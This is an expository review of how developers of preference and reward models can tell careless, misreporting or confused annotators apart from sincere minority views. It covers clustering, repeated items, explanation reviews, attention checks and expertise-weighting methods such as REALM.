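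Adding a third reward model can solve this problem but create another. A model that gives every reply the same score assigns each choice a probability of one half, which is the best prediction for someone who chooses at random. Over 50 comparisons, it typically assigns a careless person's choices a probability about four million times as high as the minority's weakened model does. The algorithm therefore places the five careless people in the third cluster, and the minority's model recovers. The developer now sees three groups, and a max-min objective treats the third as a group whose interests may need protection.

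In practice, the third model would probably not give every reply the same score. Five people make so few choices that a neural network can memorise them, so it may find accidental patterns that look like a shared taste. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes this risk in PREC, a similar clustering method. When a cluster has few users, its reward model can overfit their answers and so disrupt the next round of assignments. The paper's solution is to let every user's answers count slightly towards every cluster. In tests with 30 simulated users, PREC still did well when the researchers altered up to 28% of the labels. But they applied the noise to all users, so the tests do not show what happens when only a few people are careless.

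A small cluster of sincere people may also provide too little data to estimate their rewards accurately. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) warns that these estimates can be extremely inaccurate for a minority, and proposes learning features common to everyone from the whole population's answers, so that the model has less to learn from the minority alone. This method does not show whether a cluster is a minority or a collection of people clicking at random.

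Clustering also does not establish what each cluster represents. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes a method that divides annotators into an honest cluster and an adversarial one. The method needs extra information, such as the identity of one honest annotator, to determine which cluster is which.

### Clusters of minority perspectives

Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024), in *Voices in a Crowd*, looked for minority views without using demographics to form the groups. They trained models to predict each annotator's answers about bias in news articles or claims about global warming. They then clustered the models' internal representations of how each annotator would respond to each text. They compared the clusters with the annotators' politics, age and education only after forming them. Since the method clusters individual responses, one annotator can contribute to several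 clusters.

In the global warming data, Republicans made up 66% of one cluster but 21% of all annotators. People with higher degrees were also over-represented in the cluster. Its members tended to accept technical statements about the climate that annotators in another cluster were neutral about. Vitsakis and colleagues interpret the cluster as a minority within a minority, whose view a comparison of Democrats with Republicans would miss.

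The evidence for the clusters as a whole is weaker. The best method for the news data produced 19 clusters, of which seven differed clearly from the full data set in political makeup and four in education. The others could reflect views that cut across these traits, or just noise. The clusters' average silhouette score was 0.53. This score ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when points are closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. Vitsakis and colleagues use 0.5 as the threshold for moderately clear clusters, but say that even a good score does not guarantee that a cluster represents a meaningful perspective. They therefore read the answers in selected clusters. This can show that a view is coherent, but readers may also see the view they hope to find.

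Some researchers train on clusters that are much less distinct. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) trains a separate reward model on each of three clusters of comparisons, which have a silhouette score of 0.199. The paper attributes the low score to groups that differ in style rather than meaning. Training a separate model on each cluster prevents the largest cluster from dominating, but it does not show that the clusters represent groups of people with different values.

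Vitsakis and colleagues warn that developers could also use their method to find marginalised perspectives and delete them to improve a model's general performance. Deletion can look like an improvement if the test answers come mostly from the majority, because a model that no longer learns the minority's view will match those answers more often. They also cite work that uses similar methods to amplify minority views. A developer who does not know whether a cluster is noise could therefore delete a real minority view or give more weight to errors.

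### When people report the wrong identity

Demographic groups can fill with noise too, because developers usually rely on annotators to report their own identity. Suppose 2% of the majority tick the minority's box by mistake and every true minority member answers correctly. In a pool of 10,000 people, the recorded minority would look like this:

| True minority share | True members | Majority members who tick the wrong box | Share of recorded group who do not belong |
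|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 198 | 66% |
| 2% | 200 | 196 | 49% |
| 5% | 500 | 190 | 28% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 180 | 15% |

The same 2% error can make a real difference between the groups look smaller or larger, depending on why people ticked the wrong box. Suppose 80% of a true minority of 1% consider a joke harmful, compared with 20% of the majority. If the 198 people who ticked the wrong box did so by accident and answered the question about the joke sincerely, 40% of the recorded group would call it harmful. If they answered at random, the figure would be 60%. If they were pranksters who all chose "harmful", it would be 93%.

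For a minority of 10%, accidental errors at this rate would reduce the measured difference by only about 15%. They therefore cannot explain why demographics account for so little disagreement in large groups, though they could hide the views of very small groups.

Survey researchers have found false identities at much higher rates. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, studied opt-in polls, which people join online, often for a reward. In a 2022 experiment that Pew described in 2024, 12% of respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. So did 24% of those who claimed to be Hispanic, compared with 2% of those who didn't. The true share of Americans with such a licence rounds to zero, so at least about a quarter of the supposed Hispanic group answered falsely. The share who answered carelessly or dishonestly was probably higher, because some of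 them would have said no.

Pew Research Center suggests that people may claim to be young or Hispanic because researchers particularly want those respondents, which improves their chances of qualifying for rewards. When Pew compared polls against reliable benchmarks in 2023, errors for these two groups were on average nearly twice as large as for the general population. Annotation projects that pay to recruit under-represented groups create a similar incentive.

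Such answers can create a false and alarming picture of a group. According to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024), an Economist/YouGov poll was almost certainly wrong when it showed that one in five young Americans believed the Holocaust is a myth. Estimates of rare opinions are especially vulnerable to this error, because a few false answers can outnumber the sincere ones.

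Teenagers sometimes misreport their identity as a joke. *Family Characteristics, Transgender Identity and Emotional Symptoms in Adolescence* explains that some overreport minority membership and personal problems, which makes the minority appear too large and its link with those problems too strong. *Aspects of Gender and Sexuality* excluded 1,449 pupils (2.0%) from a Finnish school survey because their stated ages did not fit their school year, partly to remove such answers.

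Researchers can also look for implausible answers on unrelated subjects. *Adolescents with same-sex interest* excluded pupils who reported both suffering from at least six of eight faults in their school building and brushing their teeth less than once a week. This removed 1.6% of boys and 0.4% of girls in comprehensive schools. Meeting the rule was strongly associated with reporting same-sex interest, as one would expect if some pupils were joking about both, but this does not show that any particular pupil was joking. *Family Characteristics, Transgender Identity and Emotional Symptoms in Adolescence* also excluded pupils who reported extremely poor hearing, sight and mobility together, which would remove a pupil who really had all three disabilities.

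Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) found that checking respondents' identities against voter files increased error because it removed valid cases. Trap questions and an automated screening service improved the data somewhat. According to Pew, polls that recruit people offline by random sampling are generally immune to bogus respondents. Few annotation projects recruit this way.

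### Testing whether a group is real

A developer can divide the items into two random halves, cluster the annotators separately on each, and check whether the same cluster appears in both. Two sets of five people drawn at random from a pool of 100 would have only 0.25 people in common on average, so an overlap of four or five is unlikely to be chance. But this test does not rule out carelessness, because people who click at random will fit every other group badly on both halves and so may form the same cluster each time.

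Predicting held-out answers is a more informative test. The developer trains a model on some of the cluster's answers and tests it on others, preferably from different members of the cluster. The model should predict these answers better than a model of the majority does, and better than models trained on randomly shuffled groups, the control that Orlikowski and colleagues used in 2023. A model that has only memorised random choices will fail this test.

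A developer using this test can still mistake a fixed habit for a shared view, so they should also check whether group members agree on new items more often than they would from habit alone. The table shows the expected results if the annotators in the example pool go back to labelling items as "harmful" or "not harmful" and each model has learned its group's pattern perfectly.

| Cluster | Correct predictions from its own model | Correct predictions from the majority's model | Covariance between members on new items |
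|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 95% | 72.5% | 0.19 |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Constant | 100% | 70% | 0 |

The constant annotators pass the prediction test easily, because a model only has to answer "not harmful" every time, but they fail the covariance test. The minority passes both tests, but only if the new items include enough contested ones. If the groups disagreed on 5% of items instead of 25%, only about five in every 100 held-out answers would help distinguish the minority's model from the majority's, and a sincere minority could fail because the test was too small.

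All these tests can miss pranksters who give extreme answers only on items about the minority they claim to belong to. They can also miss people who make the same misreading or use the same chatbot to answer. To detect these annotators, a developer needs evidence from outside the labels, such as the annotators' explanations or their responses to questions with known answers.

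## Repeated questions, explanations and attention checks

A developer can check how consistent annotators are, without comparing them with anyone else, by asking them the same questions twice. In the example pool, minority members follow their group's view as reliably as majority members follow theirs, so both groups repeat their answers equally often. The table assumes that annotators have forgotten their first answers and make errors independently each time.

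| Annotator | Agrees with the consensus answer | Agrees with own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 95% | 90.5% |
| Minority | 72.5% | 90.5% |
| Random | 50% | 50% |
| Constant | 70% | 100% |

Suppose the developer repeats 20 items and keeps everyone whose answers match on at least 16. About 96% of attentive annotators would pass, whichever group they belong to, compared with 0.6% of those who answer at random. Annotators who give every item the same answer would always pass, but a few plainly harmful items would expose them. On average, the two checks together would remove the five careless annotators and three or four attentive ones. Those attentive annotators would come from both groups in proportion to their size, whereas a filter based on agreement would remove them only from the minority.

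When annotators compare the same two replies twice, the developer can also reverse the order the second time. An annotator who always picks the first reply will then contradict themselves on every repeated pair.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) mathematically compares repeated questions with expert checks. Expert checks are harder to interpret because an honest annotator may differ from an expert in taste, whereas repeated questions compare annotators only with themselves. The developer can also tie pay to how often annotators agree with themselves, but this would reward annotators who give the same answer to every question unless the developer also used reversed pairs or items with known answers.

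### How often careful people change their answers

The right pass mark depends on the task, because careful people give the same answer twice much more reliably on some tasks than on others. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes a project in which one expert marked the grammar of medieval Latin documents. The documents are formulaic, so the same word sequences came up again weeks or months later, when the expert had no record of the earlier decisions. The expert made the same decision more than 99% of the time. The paper notes that consistency is easiest on repeated phrases, and that a second annotator might have applied the scheme differently.

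Ratings are less stable but still fairly steady. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of language model responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again in reverse order after a long delay. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, depending on the question. Different annotators agreed only moderately on the same material, with correlations of 0.69 for judgments of form and 0.45 for meaning. A developer would expect this combination from people who rate carefully but apply different standards or read the question differently.

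Even an expert may fail a repeat test on interpretive tasks. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story with one of seven categories. Months later, the reader divided the myths in much the same places but labelled the segments differently, going through a similar sequence of labels but starting each one a step earlier or later. A developer who only counted matching labels could mistake this pattern for guesswork. With one reader and three texts, the study shows only that this mistake is possible.

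A changed answer may also be a correction, because annotators learn as they work. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) measured how annotators' competence developed by having them label the same texts before and after they gained experience with the task. Developers who want to detect carelessness should therefore start repeating items only after the training period.

### Similar prompts in PRISM and PluriHarms

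Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotation answers do not express a preference. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions bore little relation to their earlier answers. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. An annotator can likewise pay attention, understand the question and still have no settled view. The five causes of disagreement described earlier do not include this possibility.

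Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in two data sets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They counted 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). A broader count in the same paper, covering almost 44,000 PRISM pairs, gives 55%, so the PRISM rate depends heavily on which pairs are included.

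Many of these differences do not indicate instability, because only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical prompts and replies. In nearly all the others, the annotator scored two different replies to the same prompt and might reasonably have preferred one.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 pairs with the same prompt, reply and model. They attributed 25 to annotators having no preference. For example, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot. One annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four pairs suggested confusion or inattention, and one suggested a real but unsettled view.

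These examples show that repeated answers can be unstable, but not how often, because the researchers selected pairs that were already inconsistent. They also considered the type of content when they assigned causes, which helps explain why they attributed every inconsistency about a greeting to a lack of preference.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. Only seven pairs of prompts were similar enough to include, and Ghafouri and colleagues considered three of them equivalent. In each of the other four, they judged one prompt to be more harmful. The 240 cases include about 106 in which annotators rated that prompt more than 15 points higher, even though these annotators had made the distinction the researchers expected.

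A narrower count is more informative. On the three equivalent pairs, 17% of annotators' scores differed by more than 30 points. On the other four, 8% of annotators rated the less harmful prompt at least 16 points higher. Whether two prompts are equivalent is also debatable. The prompts in one pair asked, in different words, how to manipulate a nuclear reactor while defeating its safety systems. One person rated them 100 and 0, which is hard to defend, but the average ratings were 80 and 65. Annotators as a whole apparently considered the first version more harmful, perhaps because it mentioned ignoring alarms.

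### Consistency and strict ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistency affects conclusions about harm. For this they used a different measure, which involves no repeated or reworded questions. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same person's ratings

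The random sets have as many prompts as the theme. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across prompts in general, which the researchers treat as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts about 13 points more harmful, on average, than those with above-median ratios. The correlation between an annotator's ratio and average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency leans towards leniency and is not neutral noise.

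This conclusion does not follow, because strictness alone can lower the ratio. Someone who always answers 100 will pass any repeat test without reading the prompts. Dividing by each person's overall variance adjusts for people who use little of the scale, but strictness can still affect the ratio. Suppose a third of the 150 prompts are severe, a third borderline and a third harmless, and a theme contains five severe prompts and five borderline ones. A strict annotator gives 100 to every severe or borderline prompt and 0 to the rest, while a lenient one gives 100 only to severe prompts and 0 to the rest. Both would give the same answers next year. The strict annotator has an average rating of 67 and a ratio of 0, because all ten prompts in the theme get the same score. The lenient annotator has an average of 33 and a ratio of about 1.2.

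This could happen in PluriHarms, since Li and colleagues chose prompts of every level of harm and favoured borderline ones. The ratios also varied far more between themes than between annotators. In a statistical model that included personal traits, differences between themes accounted for about half of the remaining variation, and stable differences between annotators for about a ninth. This suggests that the ratio depends largely on how mixed a theme's prompts are.

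Two of the paper's summary figures also need careful reading. The paper says that filtering out inconsistent annotators shifts average ratings by more than 13 points, but 13 points is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the pool. Removing one half would shift the average by about half as much. The paper also says that filtering changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The underlying simulation repeatedly drew panels of five annotators. Compared with panels from the whole pool, the majority verdict changed on 17 of 150 prompts for panels from the more consistent half, and on 11 for panels from the less consistent half. The reported percentage is close to the sum of the two, 28 out of 150. If that is where it comes from, filtering out the inconsistent half changed 11% of verdicts. Using a random half would also have changed some verdicts, especially on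 borderline prompts, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, gender, race, education, income, politics and several psychological measures were only weakly related to the ratio, so a developer could not screen for whatever it measures by recruiting different kinds of people. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency produces better reward models.

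### Labels that their own authors reject

A developer can use explanations to check whether an annotator still stands by an answer after thinking again. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) built a data set around this idea. Four annotators with training in linguistics read 500 pairs of short texts and decided whether the second text followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each.

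At least a month later, the same four annotators saw all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label on an item as an error if every annotator who had chosen it rejected their own explanation for it.

In one item, annotators read that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, then judged whether they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradiction" and explained that the price in the text was 5 or 6 cents, not $5. On review, the same annotator rejected this explanation, presumably because a minimum price doesn't determine the maximum. Two of the other three annotators accepted it, but the label still counted as an error because the annotator who chose it had withdrawn it.

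Annotators stood by 89% of their explanations. The review removed 129 of the 878 labels, and the average number of labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), rose from 0.35 to 0.50. Errors therefore caused a substantial part of the disagreement, but most of the variety in labels remained. Weber-Genzel and colleagues took the items from a collection in which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the proportions may not hold for ordinary texts.

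They then tested whether cheaper methods could find the same 129 errors. Each method ranked the labels from most to least suspicious. A ranking's average precision is high when the true errors are near the top.

| Ranking method | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 15% | 15 |
| Datamaps | 23% | 24 |
| GPT-4, with explanations | 31% | 46 |
| How many of 100 crowd workers chose the label | 33% | 35 |
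| How many of the four annotators chose the label | 41% | 42 |
| Approval by the other annotators | 47% | 47 |

Datamaps trains a small language model on the labels and flags those that are hard for the model to learn as suspect. It did little better than chance on its own, but using it to break ties between labels chosen by the same number of the four annotators gave the highest average precision of any method, 50%. Even the other annotators' approval was an unreliable guide. Deleting the 100 labels with the least approval would have removed 53 that the annotators who gave them still defended. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model might do better.

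Defining error as self-rejection has its own weaknesses. The annotators saw everyone's explanations before they judged their own, so some may have given up a defensible minority reading because nobody else shared it. Others may be slow to admit a mistake. Chew and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that rejecting one's own label depended strongly on the annotator and hardly at all on the item. In their model, a typical annotator rejects about 7% of their own explanations, compared with 21% for an annotator one standard deviation more self-critical and 2% for one a standard deviation less so. These estimates are rough because there were only four annotators, but they suggest that the number of errors counted depends partly on people's willingness to change their minds.

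The two ways of defining an error give different results on ambiguous items. Chew and colleagues found that the odds of departing from the consensus were about nine times as high on these items, but the odds of rejecting one's own answer were about a third lower. Annotators who disagreed about an unclear text mostly still thought their own reading made sense.

In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) tested whether removing the rejected labels improves training. They trained two small classifiers to predict how 100 crowd workers had split on other items. Removing the rejected labels made the predictions worse. The error, measured as Kullback-Leibler divergence (zero when the predicted shares match the real ones), rose from 0.17 to 0.25 in both classifiers.

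This does not show that the labels were valid. Crowd workers make mistakes too, and a classifier that allows for those mistakes will predict their answers better. The measure also gives better scores to predictions that spread probability widely. Three of the language models that Zuo and colleagues used wrote an explanation for every possible label, in effect giving each label a one-third share of every item. Classifiers trained on those uninformative shares had a divergence of only 0.12, better than that of classifiers trained on the linguists' original labels. To find out whether removing errors helps, a developer would need test answers that have been through the same review.

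### Attention checks and response times

Most projects use simpler checks. Li and colleagues put three attention checks among the PluriHarms prompts. In each, the annotator had to give a rating within a stated range, such as 40 to 60. They excluded the 8 of 108 participants (7%) who failed any check. If all three ranges were that wide, someone who placed the slider at random would pass all three less than 1% of the time. Someone who left it at 50 would pass any check with a range of 40 to 60, so the ranges need to vary.

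Such checks do not penalise unusual values, because the instruction has one correct response whatever the annotator thinks about harm. Items with an obvious answer are slightly less neutral. Li and colleagues included three plainly harmful prompts, which averaged 92, and three harmless ones, which averaged 7. Such clear prompts can expose people who give everything the same score. The less obvious the answer, the more an item tests agreement. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* avoided this problem by including pairs of identical responses, for which the correct judgment is a matter of fact.

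An attention check shows only whether someone was reading at that moment. All the annotators in Ghafouri and colleagues' PluriHarms results had passed all three checks, including the person who rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. The researchers take this as evidence that inattention does not mainly explain the inconsistency. The evidence is weak, because a person can notice three odd instructions in an hour and still skim much of the rest.

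A careful annotator may also fail a check because of trouble with the language of the instructions or with setting a slider precisely on a phone. If these difficulties are more common in one group, excluding annotators who fail will shrink that group, even though the check has nothing to do with values. Li and colleagues' eight exclusions are too few to show whether this happens, and their participants were all in the United States and had passed an English test. A developer with a more varied pool should compare failure rates by language, device and group before excluding anyone.

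Response times are easy to record but hard to interpret. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled batches of tweets, and the median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9. Most of the acceleration came early, while agreement held steady, so people can get faster with practice without doing worse work. Agreement dropped most sharply later, after the pace had levelled off. The annotators also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about.

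Long runs of the same label may be a more useful warning sign. In the same project, each of the three annotators produced longer runs over time, and for two of them the increase was clearest from the fifth batch onward, when agreement fell. A real pattern in the material can produce long runs, so a developer should present items in random order before treating long runs as a warning.

Annotation times can mislead. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* measured the time between consecutive submissions and ignored gaps of less than one minute or more than twenty because they probably meant skipped texts or breaks. This makes sense for estimating how fast people normally work, but it removes the short gaps that a developer would need to find careless annotators.

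### Answers written by language models

Attention checks and time limits do little to catch annotators who paste the task into a chatbot. The chatbot can follow an instruction to give a rating between 40 and 60, recognise two identical responses and rate plainly harmful prompts as harmful. The annotator can wait before submitting to avoid a suspiciously short response time. Repeated questions may not help either, because the chatbot can give the same answer twice.

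Explanations offer limited protection against annotator error, because a fluent explanation is poor evidence that a person considered the question. Zuo and colleagues asked four language models to justify possible labels for the VariErr items and allowed them to decline. The models justified nearly all the labels, while the linguists had found reasons for only 1.76 labels per item on average.

Asking a model to review its own explanations removed some of the excess, but the scores depended on how the explanations were presented. The smallest Llama model gave its explanations an average validity score of 0.80 when they were shown one at a time, and 0.50 when all its explanations for an item were shown together. The best combination of model and presentation found the linguists' errors with an average precision of 27%, below GPT-4's 31%.

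AI can also influence annotators who do the work themselves. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) describes a study in which people marked unusual events in videos, some with AI suggestions. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (identical), agreement was 0.67 among assisted annotators and 0.62 among unassisted ones. Some of this increase may be harmless, since unassisted annotators varied considerably in exactly where they marked the start and end of an event. But a developer could not tell from the higher agreement whether the suggestions had made annotators more precise or replaced their judgment.

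Where developers use language models openly as annotators, they still need to know which of the models' departures from human labels are mistakes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose having two more people label a sample, and using their departures from the reference labels to estimate how ambiguous the task is:

errors due to the task = model's error rate × people's error rate / (people's error rate + model's error rate)

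If the model errs on 30% of items and people err on 10%, the formula attributes 7.5 percentage points of the model's error rate to the task and 22.5 to the model. Xu and colleagues apply it separately to small and large errors on a rating scale. The division is partly arbitrary. When people and the model err equally often, the formula always attributes exactly half of the model's errors to the task, even if all of them come from ambiguous items. It also doesn't account for whether people and the model err on the same items, which would be better evidence of a shared difficulty.

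### Costs and blind spots

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They also advise 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is cheap only when each person labels many items. Someone who labels 17 items, as in the main NUTMEG simulation, would answer nearly all of them twice.

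Rewordings cost more than repeats because someone has to write them. The researchers estimate that repeats and rewordings together add 15% to 25%, and that an expert could write 1,000 pairs in two to four hours. That allows less than 15 seconds per pair, which seems far too little given how hard it was to find equivalent prompts in PluriHarms.

Of these checks, a full review of explanations takes the most annotator time. Each VariErr annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly 20 minutes per item across all four annotators. A developer could reserve the review for items on which annotators disagree.

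| Check | Extra cost | What it leaves undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | 5–10% | Fixed habits, misread instructions, missing knowledge |
| Repeats and rewordings | 15–25% | The same |
| Explanations with a later review | Over half of the first round's time again, plus the writing | Mistakes that the author still believes |
| Attention checks | About 2% for three checks in 150 items | Lapses between checks, misread instructions, missing knowledge, chatbot answers |
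| Response times | Almost nothing | Slow carelessness and every cause other than haste |

An annotator who consistently misunderstands the criterion can pass every check in the table. Ghafouri and colleagues address this problem only at their most thorough level of testing, which adds 50% or more to the cost and includes interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they understood the question.

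## Telling low expertise and misread instructions from a different standard

Annotators who read carefully and give the same answers when asked again can still disagree with the majority. Some lack a relevant fact, some understand the criterion differently from the developer, and some judge by a different standard. Many preference models use the same number to describe all of them.

### One reliability number, several explanations

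These models multiply the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by a reliability parameter β for each annotator. Researchers name this parameter after the cause they have in mind, but the cause can't be determined from its value alone. Hosseini and colleagues call it trust, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as a measure of reliability or expertise, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses it to represent commitment.

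Suppose the reward measures how informative a reply is, and one reply in every pair scores two points higher than the other. An annotator with β = 1 picks the higher-scoring reply 88% of the time. Three other people each pick it 62% of the time, so the model assigns all three a β of 0.25. One knows about a third of the subjects and guesses on the rest. Another understands every reply but cares little about extra detail. The last prefers the more informative reply in about two thirds of the pairs, but prefers the less informative one when the user is in distress, as in the remaining third.

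| Annotator | Picks the more informative reply | Repeats own earlier choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks knowledge | 88% on familiar subjects, 50% on the rest | 59% |
| Nearly indifferent | 62% on all pairs | 53% |
| Has a different aim | 88% on most pairs, 12% when the user is in distress | 79% |

A developer can tell apart annotators who lack knowledge, misread the instructions, or apply a different standard by checking where they depart from the reward and whether they do so again. But the expected repeat rate for annotators who lack knowledge assumes that they guess afresh each time rather than hold a firm false belief.

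*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also describes methods that let reliability vary with the type of prompt or the annotator's background. A model that varies reliability by prompt would show that the last person departs from the reward only when users are in distress, but it would still treat the departure as unreliability. Predicting reliability from demographics is riskier. If many members of a group share a different aim, the model may learn to treat the whole group as unreliable, including members who do not share that aim.

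*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) explicitly makes the assumption behind these methods, that "a latent true preference exists" for each comparison, even though it deals with controversial topics. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) does not assume that any hate speech label is correct. It uses the Rasch model, a method from educational testing that estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty. Without a correct label to measure ability against, the researchers interpreted "ability" as a tendency to apply the hate speech label.

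Asking annotators for rankings can also help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden annotator types, and that rankings of at least three replies are necessary. For example, someone who prefers a short, wrong reply to a long, correct one may not know which is correct, or may just dislike long replies. If that person regularly ranks short, correct replies above both, ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Many separate choices by the same person can help in a similar way.

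### What REALM learned about its annotators

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate annotators' expertise while they train a language model on the labels. Each annotator i has an expertise β_i between 0 and 1, and the probability that they give label y is

P(y) = β_i × P_model(y) + (1 − β_i) / K

Here K is the number of possible labels and P_model(y) is the probability that the language model gives to y. The formula resembles MACE with guesses spread evenly across the labels, except that the model's prediction replaces the hidden true answer. Training raises an annotator's estimated expertise when the model predicts their labels well, and labels from annotators with low estimated expertise have less influence on the model. Because the model can apply what it learns from one item to another, the method works even with a single label per item, when a majority vote has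 nothing to combine.

Most of the tests used simulated annotators with preset accuracies. In the hardest pools of three, one annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two were each right 10% of the time. Without seeing the correct answers, REALM estimated the good annotator's expertise at 0.84 to 0.98 and the others' at no more than 0.26 on four sets of questions with three to five options. On PIQA, which has two-option questions about everyday physics, it estimated the good annotator's expertise at only 0.28. The good annotator still ranked first, but a developer who dropped everyone below 0.5 would have lost them. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that with two options, the model's predictions are harder to distinguish from random guesses.

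PIQA also shows that the language model's existing knowledge matters. Someone who is right 10% of the time on two-option questions does far worse than guessing. When all three annotators labelled every question, the two bad ones could outvote the good one. Models trained on majority votes and on the Dawid-Skene model's labels were right only 39% and 35% of the time, while REALM's was right 65% of the time. The labels fitted the wrong answers better than the right ones, so what the language model had learned earlier probably determined which annotators it treated as reliable. In a separate test with nine bad annotators and one good one, REALM's accuracy fell to 44%, worse than guessing. If the language model's earlier learning does determine which annotators it treats as reliable, a minority whose views it already assigns low probability would start at a disadvantage.

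Ghiasvand and colleagues also tested REALM on labels from real people. In one data set, workers had judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. The researchers kept the 150 workers who agreed most with the gold labels (the reference answers) and the 150 who agreed least. REALM's model matched 93.5% of the gold labels in the test set, compared with 91.6% for the Dawid-Skene model and 84.9% for majority vote. On a set labelled by trained raters of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference.

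None of these tests shows that REALM would avoid giving a minority low expertise scores. Every simulated question had one right answer, and REALM ranked annotators by accuracy even when their mistakes were perfectly systematic, so consistency did not improve their rank. The test with real workers rewarded REALM for ignoring people who disagreed with the gold labels about what counts as an attack, whatever their reasons. Ghiasvand and colleagues state that they want to recover the gold labels, not model the range of annotators' views. If the gold labels expressed the majority's view in the example pool, a minority member would have an expertise of 0.45, the same as under MACE.

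### Knowledge that most annotators lack

A minority may also disagree because it knows something that most annotators do not. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which Maarten Sap and others examined tweets in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect. Learning the dialect is unlikely to have changed anyone's values, so some of the original labels were probably misreadings. The annotators may also have become more cautious once race was mentioned.

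Recruiting annotators by race does not guarantee that they know the dialect better. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 people to rate 15 posts, five of them in African American English. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found those five. The posts contained no swearing or slurs, so annotators unfamiliar with the dialect may have had little to misread.

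*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal et al., 2022) compared toxicity ratings from African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of 25,500 news comments. Overall differences were small. The control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 4% lower than the LGBTQ pool's and did not differ significantly from the African American pool's.

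These averages hide disagreements in both directions. On about 12% of comments, the African American or LGBTQ pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of those with no difference. On the comments that most divided the African American and control pools, the control pool judged 7.2% toxic and the African American pool 4.5%. We would expect this if insiders recognised some harmless remarks that outsiders misread. But with only five ratings per comment from each pool, some gaps would arise by chance, especially on comments that divide people of every background.

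Subject expertise also does not determine whether a label is an error or reflects a different standard. Goyal and colleagues describe a study in which amateurs were more likely than feminist and antiracist activists to mislabel content as racist or sexist. They also cite a classifier that was trained on expert labels and flagged tweets associated with Black users as sexist nearly twice as often as tweets associated with white users.

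### Gold questions that every group accepts

Developers often test annotators with gold questions, which have answers fixed in advance. If outsiders write the answers, annotators with inside knowledge can fail. Suppose a test has 20 questions and a pass mark of 75%, and its writers mistook harmless dialect for abuse in six of the questions. Outsiders who share the misreading give the expected answer 95% of the time, and almost all pass. Equally careful dialect speakers give the expected answer on 95% of the other 14 questions but only 5% of these six. They average 68%, and only about one in seven passes.

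Harvey and colleagues heard from researchers that gold labels will systematically miss problems if they don't represent the concept being measured. They also cite a study in which managers rejected large numbers of annotators for low agreement and refused to pay them, although the tasks were probably unclear.

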